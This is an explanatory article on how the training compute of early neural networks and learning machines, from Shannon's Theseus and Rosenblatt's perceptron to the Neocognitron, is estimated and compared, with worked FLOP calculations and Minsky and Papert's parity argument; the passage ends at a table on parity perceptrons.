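# The training compute of early neural networks, from the 1950s to the 1990s

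## How the compute of a training run is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning system. Researchers measure it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The count includes only the training run that produced the finished system. Because it depends only on the arithmetic, researchers can use it to compare machines built half a century apart.

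The neural networks and other learning machines of 1950 to 2000 needed very little compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public table of AI models, lists 40 operations for Theseus, the mechanical maze-solving mouse that Claude Shannon built at Bell Laboratories in 1950. LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits, took 2.8 trillion operations. AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition network that drew much of the field to neural networks in 2012, took about 470,000 trillion.

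Early papers rarely state the total compute of a training run, so researchers reconstructed most of the figures decades later from the details the papers do give. OpenAI did this in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, which it later extended back to 1959. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered 123 systems and concluded that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010. Their dataset was the starting point for Epoch AI's present table. Any explanation of why the early systems were so small relies on these reconstructions, so their methods and margins of error matter.

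### What a network computes

A neural network consists of units in layers, and each unit holds a number. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every dot in an image. The last layer holds the answer, such as one number for each of the ten digits. One or more layers of "hidden" units sit between them. Connections link units in one layer to units in the next, and each has a weight, a number that training adjusts.

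In the forward step, the computer calculates the values of the units layer by layer until it reaches the output. For each unit, it multiplies the value of every unit that feeds into that unit by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, which may squash it into the range from 0 to 1. Each connection requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The function requires a little more computation for each unit, but estimators ignore this because a layer usually has far more connections than units.

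Learning costs more than answering. The computer compares the output with the right answer for that example and then works backwards through the layers, a method called backpropagation. For each connection it makes two calculations:

- It multiplies the error at the receiving unit by the value of the sending unit, and adds the product to a running total. The total shows which way the weight should move, and how far.
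- It multiplies the error at the receiving unit by the weight, and adds the product to a sum at the sending unit. That sum becomes the sending unit's own error, from which the next layer down can start.

Each calculation is again one multiplication and one addition. The backward step therefore costs about twice as much as the forward step, and the two together cost three times as much as the forward step alone. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that explains the figures in the table, turns this into a rule:

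training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes

A pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole set of training examples.

A toy network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, has 100 × 20 = 2,000 connections in the first layer and 20 × 10 = 200 in the second, or 2,200 in all. A forward step takes 4,400 FLOP, and learning from one example takes 13,200. Training on 1,000 examples for 50 passes therefore takes 660 million FLOP. This is a realistic total for the period, since Epoch AI's figure for a perceptron of 1960 is 720 million.

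The factor of 3 is approximate, as the toy network shows. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI went through the equations of backpropagation layer by layer and pointed out that the first layer has no layer below it to pass an error to. The second calculation in the list above is therefore unnecessary for that layer, and its backward step takes only as many FLOP as its forward step. In the toy network, the backward step then takes 4,000 FLOP for the first layer and 800 for the second. Adding the forward step gives 9,200 FLOP per example, well below the 13,200 estimated with the factor of 3.

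The rule also leaves out the work of changing the weights. Each change takes a multiplication (by the step size) and an addition. A modern program changes the weights once for a large batch of examples, so this adds almost nothing to the total. If the toy network changes its weights after every example, as many early programs did, each example takes another 4,400 FLOP, for a total of 13,600. The rule is still close to correct here because two errors happen to cancel. Hobbhahn and Sevilla found that the ratio of backward to forward work can lie anywhere between 1 and 3, and is usually near 2 for modern deep networks. Their measurements on real networks supported this, although they warned that their measuring software miscounted some operations. For a small network of the 1980s, the uncertainty from this source is well under a factor of two.

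### Learning rules without backpropagation

The factor of 3 is not justified for many early machines, which learned in some other way. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, had a single layer of adjustable weights. The weights changed only when the machine's answer was wrong. The rule then added each input to its weight or subtracted it, depending on the direction of the mistake.

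Training a perceptron doesn't require passing errors back to an earlier layer, and its weights are corrected only after a wrong answer, with one addition per connection. Suppose a perceptron with 100 inputs and one output gets one example in five wrong. The forward step takes 200 FLOP. The correction takes 100, but happens for only one example in five, so it averages 20 per example. The total is 220 FLOP per example, or 1.1 times the forward step, whereas the rule for backpropagation would give 600. The multiplier would be 1.5 if every answer were wrong, and it falls towards 1 as the perceptron makes fewer mistakes. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the forward step needs no multiplications, and the total roughly halves.

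So an estimate for a machine of this kind has to be based on its learning rule. The standard formula would overstate the total, by a factor of three to six in this example. That error is tolerable in an estimate that only needs to be right to within a factor of ten, but it uses up much of the margin.

### Connections and weights

People often shorten the formula to 6 × weights × examples × passes, which works when each connection has its own weight, as in the toy network. The shortened formula gives too low a figure for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. A filter of 5 by 5 weights applied at 784 positions has 25 weights but 19,600 connections, and the computer has to do the arithmetic for every connection. AlexNet has some 60 million weights but about 750 million connections, so counting its weights would underestimate its compute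 by a factor of more than ten.

Epoch AI's documentation mistakenly omits the filter size from its formula for the compute of a convolutional layer. The formula therefore treats every output as if it were connected to the entire image. For a 5 by 5 filter on a 32 by 32 image, this overstates the compute by a factor of about 40. An older Epoch AI guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, has the correct formula in its table but uses the faulty one in a worked example, where the result is several thousand times too high. The AlexNet figure in the database agrees with OpenAI's independent count, so it is not affected. For the smaller convolutional networks of the 1980s and 1990s, the connections are worth recounting.

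### Machine speed, time and utilisation

The second method ignores the network and looks at the computer:

training compute = number of processors × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that peak that a program reaches. It is always below 100 per cent because processors spend time waiting for data from memory and the work rarely divides evenly among them. OpenAI assumed 33 per cent for GPUs and 17 per cent for CPUs, based on its own experience.

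AlexNet allows both calculations. Its makers trained it for between five and six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI took five and a half days and a third of peak speed, and arrived at about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. For the direct count it took 1.2 million images, 90 passes, 0.75 billion connections and the usual factors of 2 and 3, and arrived at 4.7 × 10^17. (Those rounded inputs actually multiply to 4.9 × 10^17. OpenAI presumably had a more exact number of connections.)

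OpenAI expressed the two results as 0.0058 and 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day (86,400 seconds) at 10^15 FLOP/s. This equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^20. The unit suits the large runs since 2016, but plain FLOP is easier to read for older systems such as LeNet-5, which would come to 0.00000003 petaflop/s-days.

The two estimates for AlexNet agree within 7 per cent partly by luck. Epoch AI found utilisation between 30 and 75 per cent when it tested convolutional networks on single graphics processors, and at 75 per cent the second estimate would more than double. But OpenAI published both calculations for AlexNet and four other systems, and the widest gap among the five was about 40 per cent, so the two methods support each other when the inputs are good.

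All five of those systems date from 2012 or later, and the information available for earlier ones is worse. A hypothetical workstation with a peak speed of one million FLOP/s that ran for three days at 17 per cent utilisation would have done 44 billion operations, but a paper from the 1980s may name the computer and omit the running time, or the reverse. Makers of early computers also tended to advertise speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and on a machine without floating-point hardware a single floating-point multiplication could take dozens of instructions. Epoch AI prefers direct counting when the information allows it, because hardware estimates require a guess about utilisation. For old research, direct counting is often the only choice, and its formula requires only the layout of the network, the number of examples and the number of passes.

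### What counts as an operation, and what goes uncounted

A floating-point operation works on numbers with a movable decimal point, but many early programs used whole-number arithmetic, which was much faster on the machines of the time. Epoch AI counts each integer operation as one floating-point operation and doesn't adjust for precision. Adding two small whole numbers therefore counts as much as multiplying two long fractions, although the multiplication takes far more circuitry.

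Compute is harder to count for analogue machines. Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron stored its weights as the settings of variable resistors, which small motors turned during learning, and it multiplied and added using electric currents. Such a machine has no discrete operations to count, so a FLOP figure for it can only mean the number of multiplications and additions that a digital computer would have needed to do the same job.

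The larger omission is the compute used before the final run, in failed runs and in the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher picks by hand, such as the number of hidden units or the size of the steps in which the weights change. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. It puts the share at 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher, since experiments tend to keep the hardware less busy than a final run does.

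Papers from before 2000 seldom report how many trial runs came before the published one, so the share of compute used for trial runs is unknown for the early networks. The total compute used to develop them could easily have been several times the listed figure. This matters less for comparisons between periods if the share was roughly similar in each, which is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it.

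### How far off an estimate can be

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means the compute figure should be right within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. A "Likely" figure of 10^12 FLOP therefore represents a range from 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP. These are 90 per cent intervals, so Epoch AI expects the true value to fall outside the range for about one record in ten.

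OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of 2 or 3 for systems from 2012 onwards, and only within an order of magnitude for older ones. It said older systems were harder to estimate because computer designs varied more and many papers left out the details of the machine. Where it could, it rebuilt the old networks in software and used a program to count the operations.

With margins this wide, a twofold or threefold difference between two systems of the 1960s is almost meaningless, but much larger gaps are still meaningful. AlexNet took about 170,000 times as much compute as LeNet-5. If the LeNet-5 figure were ten times too low and the AlexNet figure ten times too high, the gap would still be 1,700-fold.

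### A scale for comparison

The values below, all from Epoch AI's table, illustrate the range. OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and Elon Musk's company xAI released the model Grok 4 in July 2025.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1960 | 7.2 × 10^8 | |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 3,900 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 170,000 |
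| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need 23 years to do the arithmetic for training the perceptron. One of the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet, running at a third of its peak speed, could do the arithmetic for training LeNet-5 in five to six seconds, though LeNet-5 is probably too small a network for the card to reach that speed.

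Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of. The leading models of 2026 have probably passed it, but their developers publish too little for a firm estimate.

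## 1950 to 1961: the first learning machines

In the 1950s a few researchers in the United States built machines that changed their behaviour with experience. Some were electrical devices that stored what they had learned in relays or in the positions of knobs. Others were programs for the first large scientific computers. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some of the systems below, and each estimate is less than a billion operations.

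| System | Date listed | What held the learning | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | Relays, two for each square of a maze | 40 |
| SNARC | 1952 | About 40 motor-turned knobs | No estimate |
| Mark I Perceptron | 1957 | 512 motor-driven resistors | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| Pandemonium (Morse code) | 1959 | Numbers in a program | 6.0 × 10^8 |
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | Numbers in a program | 4.3 × 10^8 |
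| Perceptron simulations | 1960 | Numbers in a program | 7.2 × 10^8 |
| ADALINE | 1960 | 17 knobs turned by hand | 6.6 × 10^3 |

### Theseus and SNARC

Shannon's Theseus was a magnetised toy mouse in a maze of 25 squares with movable walls. Under the floor, an electromagnet on a motorised carriage pulled the mouse along, and a bank of telephone relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes) steered the carriage. On its first run, the mouse tried the directions out of each square in a fixed order until it found one without a wall. For each square, two relays stored which of the four directions the mouse had last taken to leave it. Once the mouse reached the goal, the stored directions formed a route without dead ends, which it followed on the next run.

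Theseus had no weights and did no addition or multiplication, and its only training example was the maze it stood in. Counting one operation for each direction stored during a first run would give a total of about 40, so that figure is best read as "a few dozen steps". A bigger maze would have needed two more hand-wired relays for every added square. Shannon had little reason to build one, because 25 squares were enough to show that relays could learn a route.

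SNARC, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, was closer to a neural network. Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton, designed it in 1951 and built it with Dean Edmonds, a physics student. The US Office of Naval Research provided a few thousand dollars for it. The machine had about 300 vacuum tubes and about 40 randomly connected artificial synapses. Each synapse had a knob that set the probability that an incoming signal would get through.

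When a signal got through a synapse, a capacitor held a trace of it for a short time and engaged a clutch. If the operator pressed the reward button before the trace faded, a motor from a surplus bomber autopilot pulled a chain that ran past all the synapses and turned every knob whose clutch was engaged. Connections that had just carried a signal therefore became more likely to carry one again. With this rule, the machine learned to run simulated rats, shown as moving lights, through a copy of Shannon's maze.

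Epoch AI lists SNARC without a compute figure. A count would need the number of signals and rewards in a training run, but SNARC had no set of examples, and its training had no defined end because the operator pressed the button for as long as he liked. A thousand rewards that each turned all 40 knobs would have made 40,000 changes, so the true number was probably small. Enlarging the machine was laborious. Two students had to assemble another half-dozen tubes, a motor and a clutch for every extra unit, and the tubes already failed regularly.

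### The Mark I Perceptron

Rosenblatt's group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo assembled the Mark I in the second half of 1959. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, describe a machine with three layers:

- 400 photoresistors, in a 20 by 20 grid behind a camera lens, registered each point of a picture as light or dark.
- 512 association units each received signals from a few of those points, chosen at random. Some of the wires counted for the unit and some against it, and the unit switched on when the balance passed a threshold.
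- 8 response units gave the answer. Each added up the voltages from the active association units wired to it and switched on if the sum was high enough.

Learning took place only between the association units and the response units. A motor-driven variable resistor held each association unit's weight, and the position of its shaft set the unit's output between −11 and +11 volts. The motor took about 16 minutes to turn the shaft once, so a slide shown for four seconds moved it by about 1.5 degrees. Such small movements could still matter, because a response unit could react to a signal as low as 0.005 volts.

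The wires between the photoresistors and the association units stayed fixed during training. An IBM 704, a large scientific computer, printed a random wiring plan with one page for each association unit, and someone plugged in the wires by hand. With ten wires per unit, this meant more than 5,000 connections. Hay and colleagues advised against rewiring the machine often, because the job was slow and costly and the sockets wore out and could snap off.

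Even without rewiring, clearing the machine for a new experiment took about twenty minutes. To erase what it had learned, the operator ran all the motors to one end of their range and then let them return towards zero. Each step took about ten minutes.

A slide projector supplied the pictures. Its tray held 40 or 80 slides, and its timer could be set to between 4 and 60 seconds per slide. For automatic training, the operator marked each slide with its correct answer by drilling a small hole in it, using a template. Light through the hole fell on a photoresistor in the top row, which signaled the response the machine was to learn.

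### The perceptron learning rule

In the simplest form of training, which the manual calls forced learning, the machine changed the weights of all active association units after every slide, whether or not its own answer would have been right. The error-correction procedure generally worked better. The operator let the machine answer and started the motors only for response units that had answered wrongly. With the two possible answers written as +1 and −1, the rule is:

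new weight = old weight + step × correct answer × input (only if the machine's answer was wrong)

The input is 1 for an active association unit and 0 for an inactive one. Suppose four association units have weights of 0.5, −0.2, −1.0 and 0.2, and a picture activates all of them except the second. The sum is 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the machine outputs −1. If the correct output is +1 and the step is 0.25, the three active weights rise to 0.75, −0.75 and 0.45, while the second stays at −0.2. The new sum is 0.45, so the machine now correctly outputs +1 for this picture.

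Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, proved that this procedure reaches a correct set of weights in finite time, provided that one exists and every picture keeps being shown. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a much shorter proof. In its usual modern form, the theorem also limits the number of corrections to R²/γ², where R² is the largest number of association units that any picture activates. The margin, γ, is the smallest amount by which a correct set of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, classifies any picture correctly. With 128 active units and a margin of 0.5, the limit is 128/0.25 = 512 corrections. Each correction changes 128 weights, so the corrections take at most about 66,000 additions in total. The limit does not depend on the number of pictures, so correcting the weights for an easy problem takes very little arithmetic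 even when there are many pictures.

The proof applies only when a correct set of weights exists. Rosenblatt showed that when there are more pictures than association units, at least one way of sorting them into two classes cannot be achieved with any setting of the weights. With the Mark I's 512 units, this limit applies to any set of 513 or more pictures. A larger machine could in principle learn more, so the Mark I's small size limited what it could do. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published far more damaging limits.

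### What the Mark I learned to recognise

Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported experiments in which the machine learned to pick out one target shape among others. Trained to respond to the letter X, it detected all ten test X's but also responded to 59 per cent of the other letters. A machine trained on X did better with simpler shapes such as circles and squares, raising false alarms for 17 per cent of them. In another test, showing the machine each pattern four times in slightly different positions reduced false alarms from 27 to 3 per cent.

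The aim was to find objects in aerial photographs, but actual photographs turned into a jumble of black spots on the machine's 20 by 20 grid, which had no shades of grey. The researchers instead traced ships and aircraft from photographs, filled in the outlines and copied the silhouettes onto slides. With only half of its units in use, the machine recognised the ship in all 12 positions against a plain background and in 20 of 24 against a cluttered one. It also responded to 3 of the 24 backgrounds without a ship.

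These tests were small, and the training was short. Murray expected hard tasks to need several rounds of training on targets and non-targets, but the early experiments gave the Mark I only one. Extra rounds were tedious because the slides were made by hand and the motors were slow.

### The perceptron on an IBM 704

Rosenblatt had started simulating perceptrons on an IBM 704 in the autumn of 1957, two years before the Mark I was finished. The first public demonstration, in Washington in July 1958, was also a simulation. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, it ran on a five-ton 704 at the US Weather Bureau. The program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right in about 50 trials.

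Most of the later simulation experiments, published in March 1960, also used few examples. A network with 1,000 association units learned to tell the letter X from the letter E with 20 training images, ten of each. For the harder pair of E and F, it got more than 80 per cent right after 60 images. In the largest run, a network with 500 units learned to tell squares from circles in varying positions and orientations, reaching 99.8 per cent accuracy after 10,000 training images.

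The computer needed about 3 seconds per image for 500 units and about 15 seconds for 1,000. Rosenblatt (1958) explained that the program was slow because it had to go through every connection and every association unit in turn, whereas in a physical perceptron they all worked at once. He thought no digital computer could approach the speed of a physical perceptron.

The Mark I turned out to have no such advantage. If every association unit is active, the most weights that each system could change per second are:

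| System | Weights | Time per image | Weight changes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I, fastest timer setting | 512 | 4 s | 128 |
| Mark I, slowest timer setting | 512 | 60 s | 9 |
| IBM 704, smaller network | 500 | 3 s | 167 |
| IBM 704, larger network | 1,000 | 15 s | 67 |

In practice only some of the units were active for any one image, which lowers all four rates. The special-purpose Mark I and the general-purpose 704 had about the same rate. The Mark I changed all its weights at the same time, but each motor needed seconds to turn its shaft noticeably. The 704 could do up to 12,000 floating-point additions per second, enough to update 500 weights in about 0.04 seconds, but it spent nearly all of the 3 seconds on other work, mainly finding which association units the image had activated.

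Doubling the network made the simulation five times slower, and limited memory is a likely reason. With ten connections per unit, the wiring list for 1,000 units has 10,000 entries, and a 704 had between 4,096 and 32,768 words of fast memory, depending on the model. Rosenblatt later listed the lack of fast memory and speed among the main difficulties of simulation.

### ADALINE

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff built a much smaller machine. ADALINE, short for "adaptive linear neuron", was a single unit in a box. The operator entered a pattern, such as a simple letter, on a 4 by 4 grid of switches. Each switch had a knob that set its weight, and one more knob set a constant, for 17 weights in all. A meter showed how far the weighted sum was from the desired value, and the operator turned the knobs to reduce the difference.

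Widrow and Hoff's rule, known as the least-mean-squares rule, differs from Rosenblatt's in one important respect. It uses the size of the error as well as its direction:

new weight = old weight + step × (desired value − sum) × input (after every example)

With the same four weights as before, the sum is −0.3 and the desired value is 1, so the error is 1.3. A step of 0.25 changes each active weight by 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325. The weights become 0.825, −0.2, −0.675 and 0.525, and the sum rises to 0.675. The sum is now on the correct side of zero, so a perceptron would stop there, but ADALINE continues. The next time the same pattern appears, the error is 0.325, each active weight rises by another 0.08, and the sum reaches 0.92. (ADALINE's inputs were +1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0, so in the real machine every knob moved each time.) The rule makes the average squared error small, and still gives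 a sensible compromise when no set of weights gets every example right.

Each presentation takes about 4 operations per weight, 2 for the sum and 2 for the change, or 68 for 17 weights. Epoch AI's figure of 6,600 operations is therefore about 100 presentations. An operator who took one second per knob would have needed about half an hour for them. Adjusting the knobs by hand was the slowest part of training, and it made a network of a thousand such units infeasible. Widrow and Hoff soon developed the memistor to replace the knob. It was a resistor whose value changed as an electric current plated copper onto it.

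### Pandemonium and the checkers program

Other learning systems were computer programs, which needed no knobs or wires. The two best known from 1959 both have training compute figures in the hundreds of millions. Oliver Selfridge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed one of them, Pandemonium, as a general scheme for recognising patterns. He applied it to hand-sent Morse code, in which the lengths of dots and dashes vary with the operator. He called the program's parts demons. Some demons measured features of the signal, such as the length of a mark. Others, one for each possible answer, computed a weighted sum of the features, and the program chose the answer with the highest sum.

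Pandemonium improved its weights by hill climbing, which means changing a weight a little, measuring the performance again and keeping the change if the result is better. This needs no theory of errors, but it's wasteful because each trial change has to be tested on many examples, whereas the perceptron rule would have changed the weights after a single mistake. If judging one Morse symbol takes 100 operations and each test uses 1,000 symbols, then Epoch AI's total of 600 million operations is enough for only 6,000 trial changes.

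Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions using a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the balance of pieces, drawn from a list of 38. At each turn it compared the score of the present position with the score it got by looking ahead. If the look-ahead score was higher, the present position was better than the weights implied, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favor. It replaced features that proved useless with others from the list.

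Samuel's checkers program learned by playing against a copy of itself, so it needed no prepared examples. Samuel reported that it needed 8 to 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. Nearly all of that time went into searching through possible moves. Updating the weights took very little, since even a thousand turns would require at most 16,000 weight changes.

Samuel also tried rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores. It collected about 53,000 positions, far too many for the computer's fast memory, so it kept them on magnetic tape. The weighted sum needed almost no memory, but it could use only the features Samuel had thought of.

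### Two figures for one perceptron

The entries for the Mark I and for the 1960 simulations describe the same design with almost the same number of weights, yet one lists 690,000 operations and the other 720 million. Ordinary uncertainty can't explain the gap, because even if both figures had Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, a factor of 30 either way, their ranges would not quite meet.

The larger figure for the perceptron was probably calculated by multiplying running time by peak speed, as if the computer had done nothing but useful arithmetic, and so were the figures for Samuel's program and Pandemonium. For Samuel's program, ten hours at 12,000 operations per second comes to 432 million operations, the value in the table. The learning curves in Rosenblatt's 1958 article run to 10,000 examples in each of two classes. At 3 seconds per image, those 20,000 images take 60,000 seconds, which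 at the same speed makes exactly 720 million operations. The Pandemonium figure would be 50,000 seconds on the same computer, also a round number.

The Mark I figure of 690,000 operations looks more like a count of the arithmetic in a short training run. With ten wires per association unit, one slide requires about 5,100 additions to find the active units, up to 512 to compute the responses and up to 512 to change the weights, or about 6,100 operations in all. The figure would therefore cover about 110 slides. That number is plausible for the time, because Rosenblatt wrote in 1958 that a perceptron should be shown 100 to 200 squares and a sample of circles before anyone relied on its answers.

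On this reconstruction, most of the thousandfold gap comes from the number of images, 20,000 against about 110, which is a factor of roughly 180. The remaining factor of 6 comes from the method, because the 704 could do 36,000 operations in the time it spent on each image, but the network needed only about 6,000. The date of the Mark I entry, January 1957, is also confusing because it is the month of Rosenblatt's first report on the perceptron, long before there was a machine to train.

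Even within the 1960 simulations, the compute figure depends on the experiment. The run that taught a network the letters X and E used twenty images at 15 seconds each. By the same machine-time method, that comes to 3.6 million operations, one two-hundredth of the listed figure. Compute figures for this decade therefore describe a particular experiment rather than a design, and a trend line that starts from the Mark I will look very different from one that starts from the simulations.

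The machine-time figures probably overstate the arithmetic done, but they show how long the longest runs lasted. All three are below the total for a 704 running at full speed for a day, which was about a billion operations. A 704 was expensive and shared, and Rosenblatt's group depended partly on the goodwill of others for access. He thanked the Atomic Energy Commission for the use of the computing centre at New York University.

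### What a larger perceptron would have needed

Rosenblatt wanted larger machines. In 1958 he wrote that the cost of an association unit had to fall to a few hundredths of the cost of building one from conventional parts. In 1962 he wrote that two problems were still unsolved, how to store an adjustable weight in a cheap device and how to wire large numbers of components together cheaply. He called the Mark I's motors and plugboards "both intolerable solutions for very large systems". Groups at Stanford Research Institute and the company Aeronutronic had developed magnetic weights, and Cornell was trying an electrochemical one, but he expected these to be intermediate solutions at best.

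He was less worried about simulation. He thought a computer like the 704 or its successor, the 7090, could handle scaled-down versions of most research problems, and that researchers had not yet reached the limits of such computers' usefulness. His theory also suggested that longer training would improve performance on simple tasks only slightly. For a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, he predicted that training on 100 squares and 100 circles would be enough for it to classify new examples correctly 85 per cent of the time. Unlimited training would raise this only to 88.7 per cent. More association units would raise it further, towards 100 per cent.

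But adding association units meant adding more random, untrained connections. Rosenblatt had experimented with procedures that also adjusted the connections between the sensory and association units, but in 1962 he still listed an efficient method for this as an open problem. Without one, most of the connections in a larger perceptron would have stayed untrained, however much computer time he had.

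## 1962 to 1985: pattern recognisers that grew no larger

For more than twenty years after Rosenblatt's simulations, researchers built learning systems that took less compute to train than his largest run. Epoch AI lists fifteen systems from 1962 to 1985 and has compute figures for seven, all below the 720 million operations of the 1960 perceptron.

| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 1960 perceptron |
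|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decision functions (Bell Laboratories) | 1962 | Handwritten digits | 1.6 × 10^6 | 0.2% |
| Print recognition logic (IBM) | 1963 | Printed characters | 2.2 × 10^7 | 3% |
| Heuristic reinforcement learning (Purdue) | 1965 | Automatic control | 1.1 × 10^6 | 0.2% |
| Speaker verification (IBM) | 1966 | Checking who is speaking | 1.1 × 10^8 | 15% |
| Cognitron | 1975 | Simple patterns | 5.2 × 10^6 | 0.7% |
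| Neocognitron | 1980 | Digits in any position | 2.7 × 10^8 | 38% |
| Pole balancer (Massachusetts) | 1983 | Balancing a pole on a cart | 3.2 × 10^8 | 44% |

The perceptron's figure probably measures machine time, though, and its 20,000 images required only about 120 million arithmetic operations. By that count, the Neocognitron and the pole balancer used two to three times as much compute. That growth over 23 years is within the error of the estimates. The record is also incomplete, since none of the four systems listed between the end of 1966 and the Cognitron has a compute figure.

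### Digits, print and voices

Bell Laboratories wanted a machine to read the handwritten tickets on which telephone operators recorded long-distance calls. William Highleyman built a scanner that turned each digit into a 12 by 12 grid of ones and zeros, which he stored on a punched card. He then fitted a linear decision function for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Each function was a weighted sum of the 144 points in the grid, and the sign of the sum decided between the two digits.

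Highleyman (2017) recalled in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* that he collected digits from 50 people, adjusted the weights step by step on half of the samples and tested them on the other half. The functions identified 73 per cent correctly. That was useless for billing, and Bell Laboratories ended the project.

If each person wrote every digit once, he had 250 training digits. Multiplying 250 by 45 functions and 144 weights gives 1.62 million, the figure in the table, so the estimate is apparently based on one operation per weight and a single pass through the digits. Adjusting the weights step by step must have taken more operations. A hundred passes over the 50 relevant digits for each pair, at two operations per weight, would take 65 million, still less than a tenth of the perceptron's figure.

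Later work on the same characters improved the results without a much larger network. John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) measured edges in different parts of the image with 84 hand-designed detectors, then trained a network on those measurements with a version of the perceptron rule (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). The error fell to 12 per cent on digits. On letters and digits together it was 31.7 per cent, but human readers also got 15.7 per cent wrong, and the SRI group concluded that it needed more and better data.

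Print was much easier to recognise, and IBM's products for reading it had little to gain from a bigger learning system. Kamentsky and Liu wrote a program that designed its own recognition circuits. One routine searched for circuits that met the hardware constraints, and another measured how well each circuit told sample characters apart. The finished logic had between 39 and 96 AND gates, each of which switches on only when all its inputs are on. Training meant choosing circuits, so the 22 million operations in the table must refer to the search. Liu's follow-up, *A Programmed Algorithm for Designing Multifont Character Recognition Logics* (1964), reached a few errors per thousand typewritten characters in 6 to 11 fonts. In *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*, Griffin, King and Tunis used a variant of Rosenblatt's training method for the magnetic-ink characters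 used by banks.

A large computer could have finished each of the three runs from Bell Laboratories and IBM quickly. The IBM 7090, the 704's successor, did roughly 100,000 floating-point operations per second. At that speed, based on the listed totals, Highleyman's functions would have taken 16 seconds, the print logic under four minutes and speaker verification under twenty minutes. But Bell Laboratories had only one 7090, and Highleyman remembered that none of its time could be spared for reading tickets, so he designed his classifier as a circuit of resistors.

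### Minsky and Papert's argument about scale

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analysed how a perceptron must grow with the size of the picture it classifies. Their perceptron, like the Mark I, combines fixed units with trained output weights, but each unit can compute any yes-or-no function of a few picture points. The order of a task is the smallest number k such that a perceptron can do the task with units connected to at most k points each. A perceptron for a low-order task stays manageable on a large picture.

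Their main example was parity, which means deciding whether the number of dark points is odd. Take three points, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 1 if dark and 0 if light, and let each unit be a "mask" that switches on when all of its points are dark. This perceptron gets every pattern right by answering "odd" when

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃ > ½

With no dark points the sum is 0. With one it is 1, with two it is 2 − 2 = 0, and with three it is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1.

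Units connected to only two points can't compute the parity of three points, however many units there are. Parity depends only on the number of dark points, m. If such a perceptron worked, averaging it over all orderings of the three points would therefore give another that worked and whose sum depended only on m. With units of at most two points, that sum is at most quadratic in m, so it crosses the threshold at most twice. Parity needs three crossings, between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. The same argument shows that parity on n points has order n, so at least one unit must connect to every point. The Mark I's association units had about ten wires each, so it could not have computed the parity of its 400 points with any number of units.

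The weights also grow as points are added. With whole-number weights, the weight of the largest mask equals the total of the sums for all odd patterns minus the total for all even ones, apart from its sign. For three points that is 4 × 1 − 4 × 0 = 4. Each extra point doubles the number of odd patterns, and each odd sum must exceed each even sum by at least 1, so for n points the size of this weight is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. This growth also raises the limit on the number of corrections a perceptron makes in training, R²/γ². For the weights above, with the threshold counted as one more weight, the limit is exactly 10ⁿ.

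| Points | Masks needed | Largest weight | Limit on corrections | Connections with counting units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 10^10 | 110 |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10^120 | 1.3 × 10^120 | 10^400 | 160,400 |

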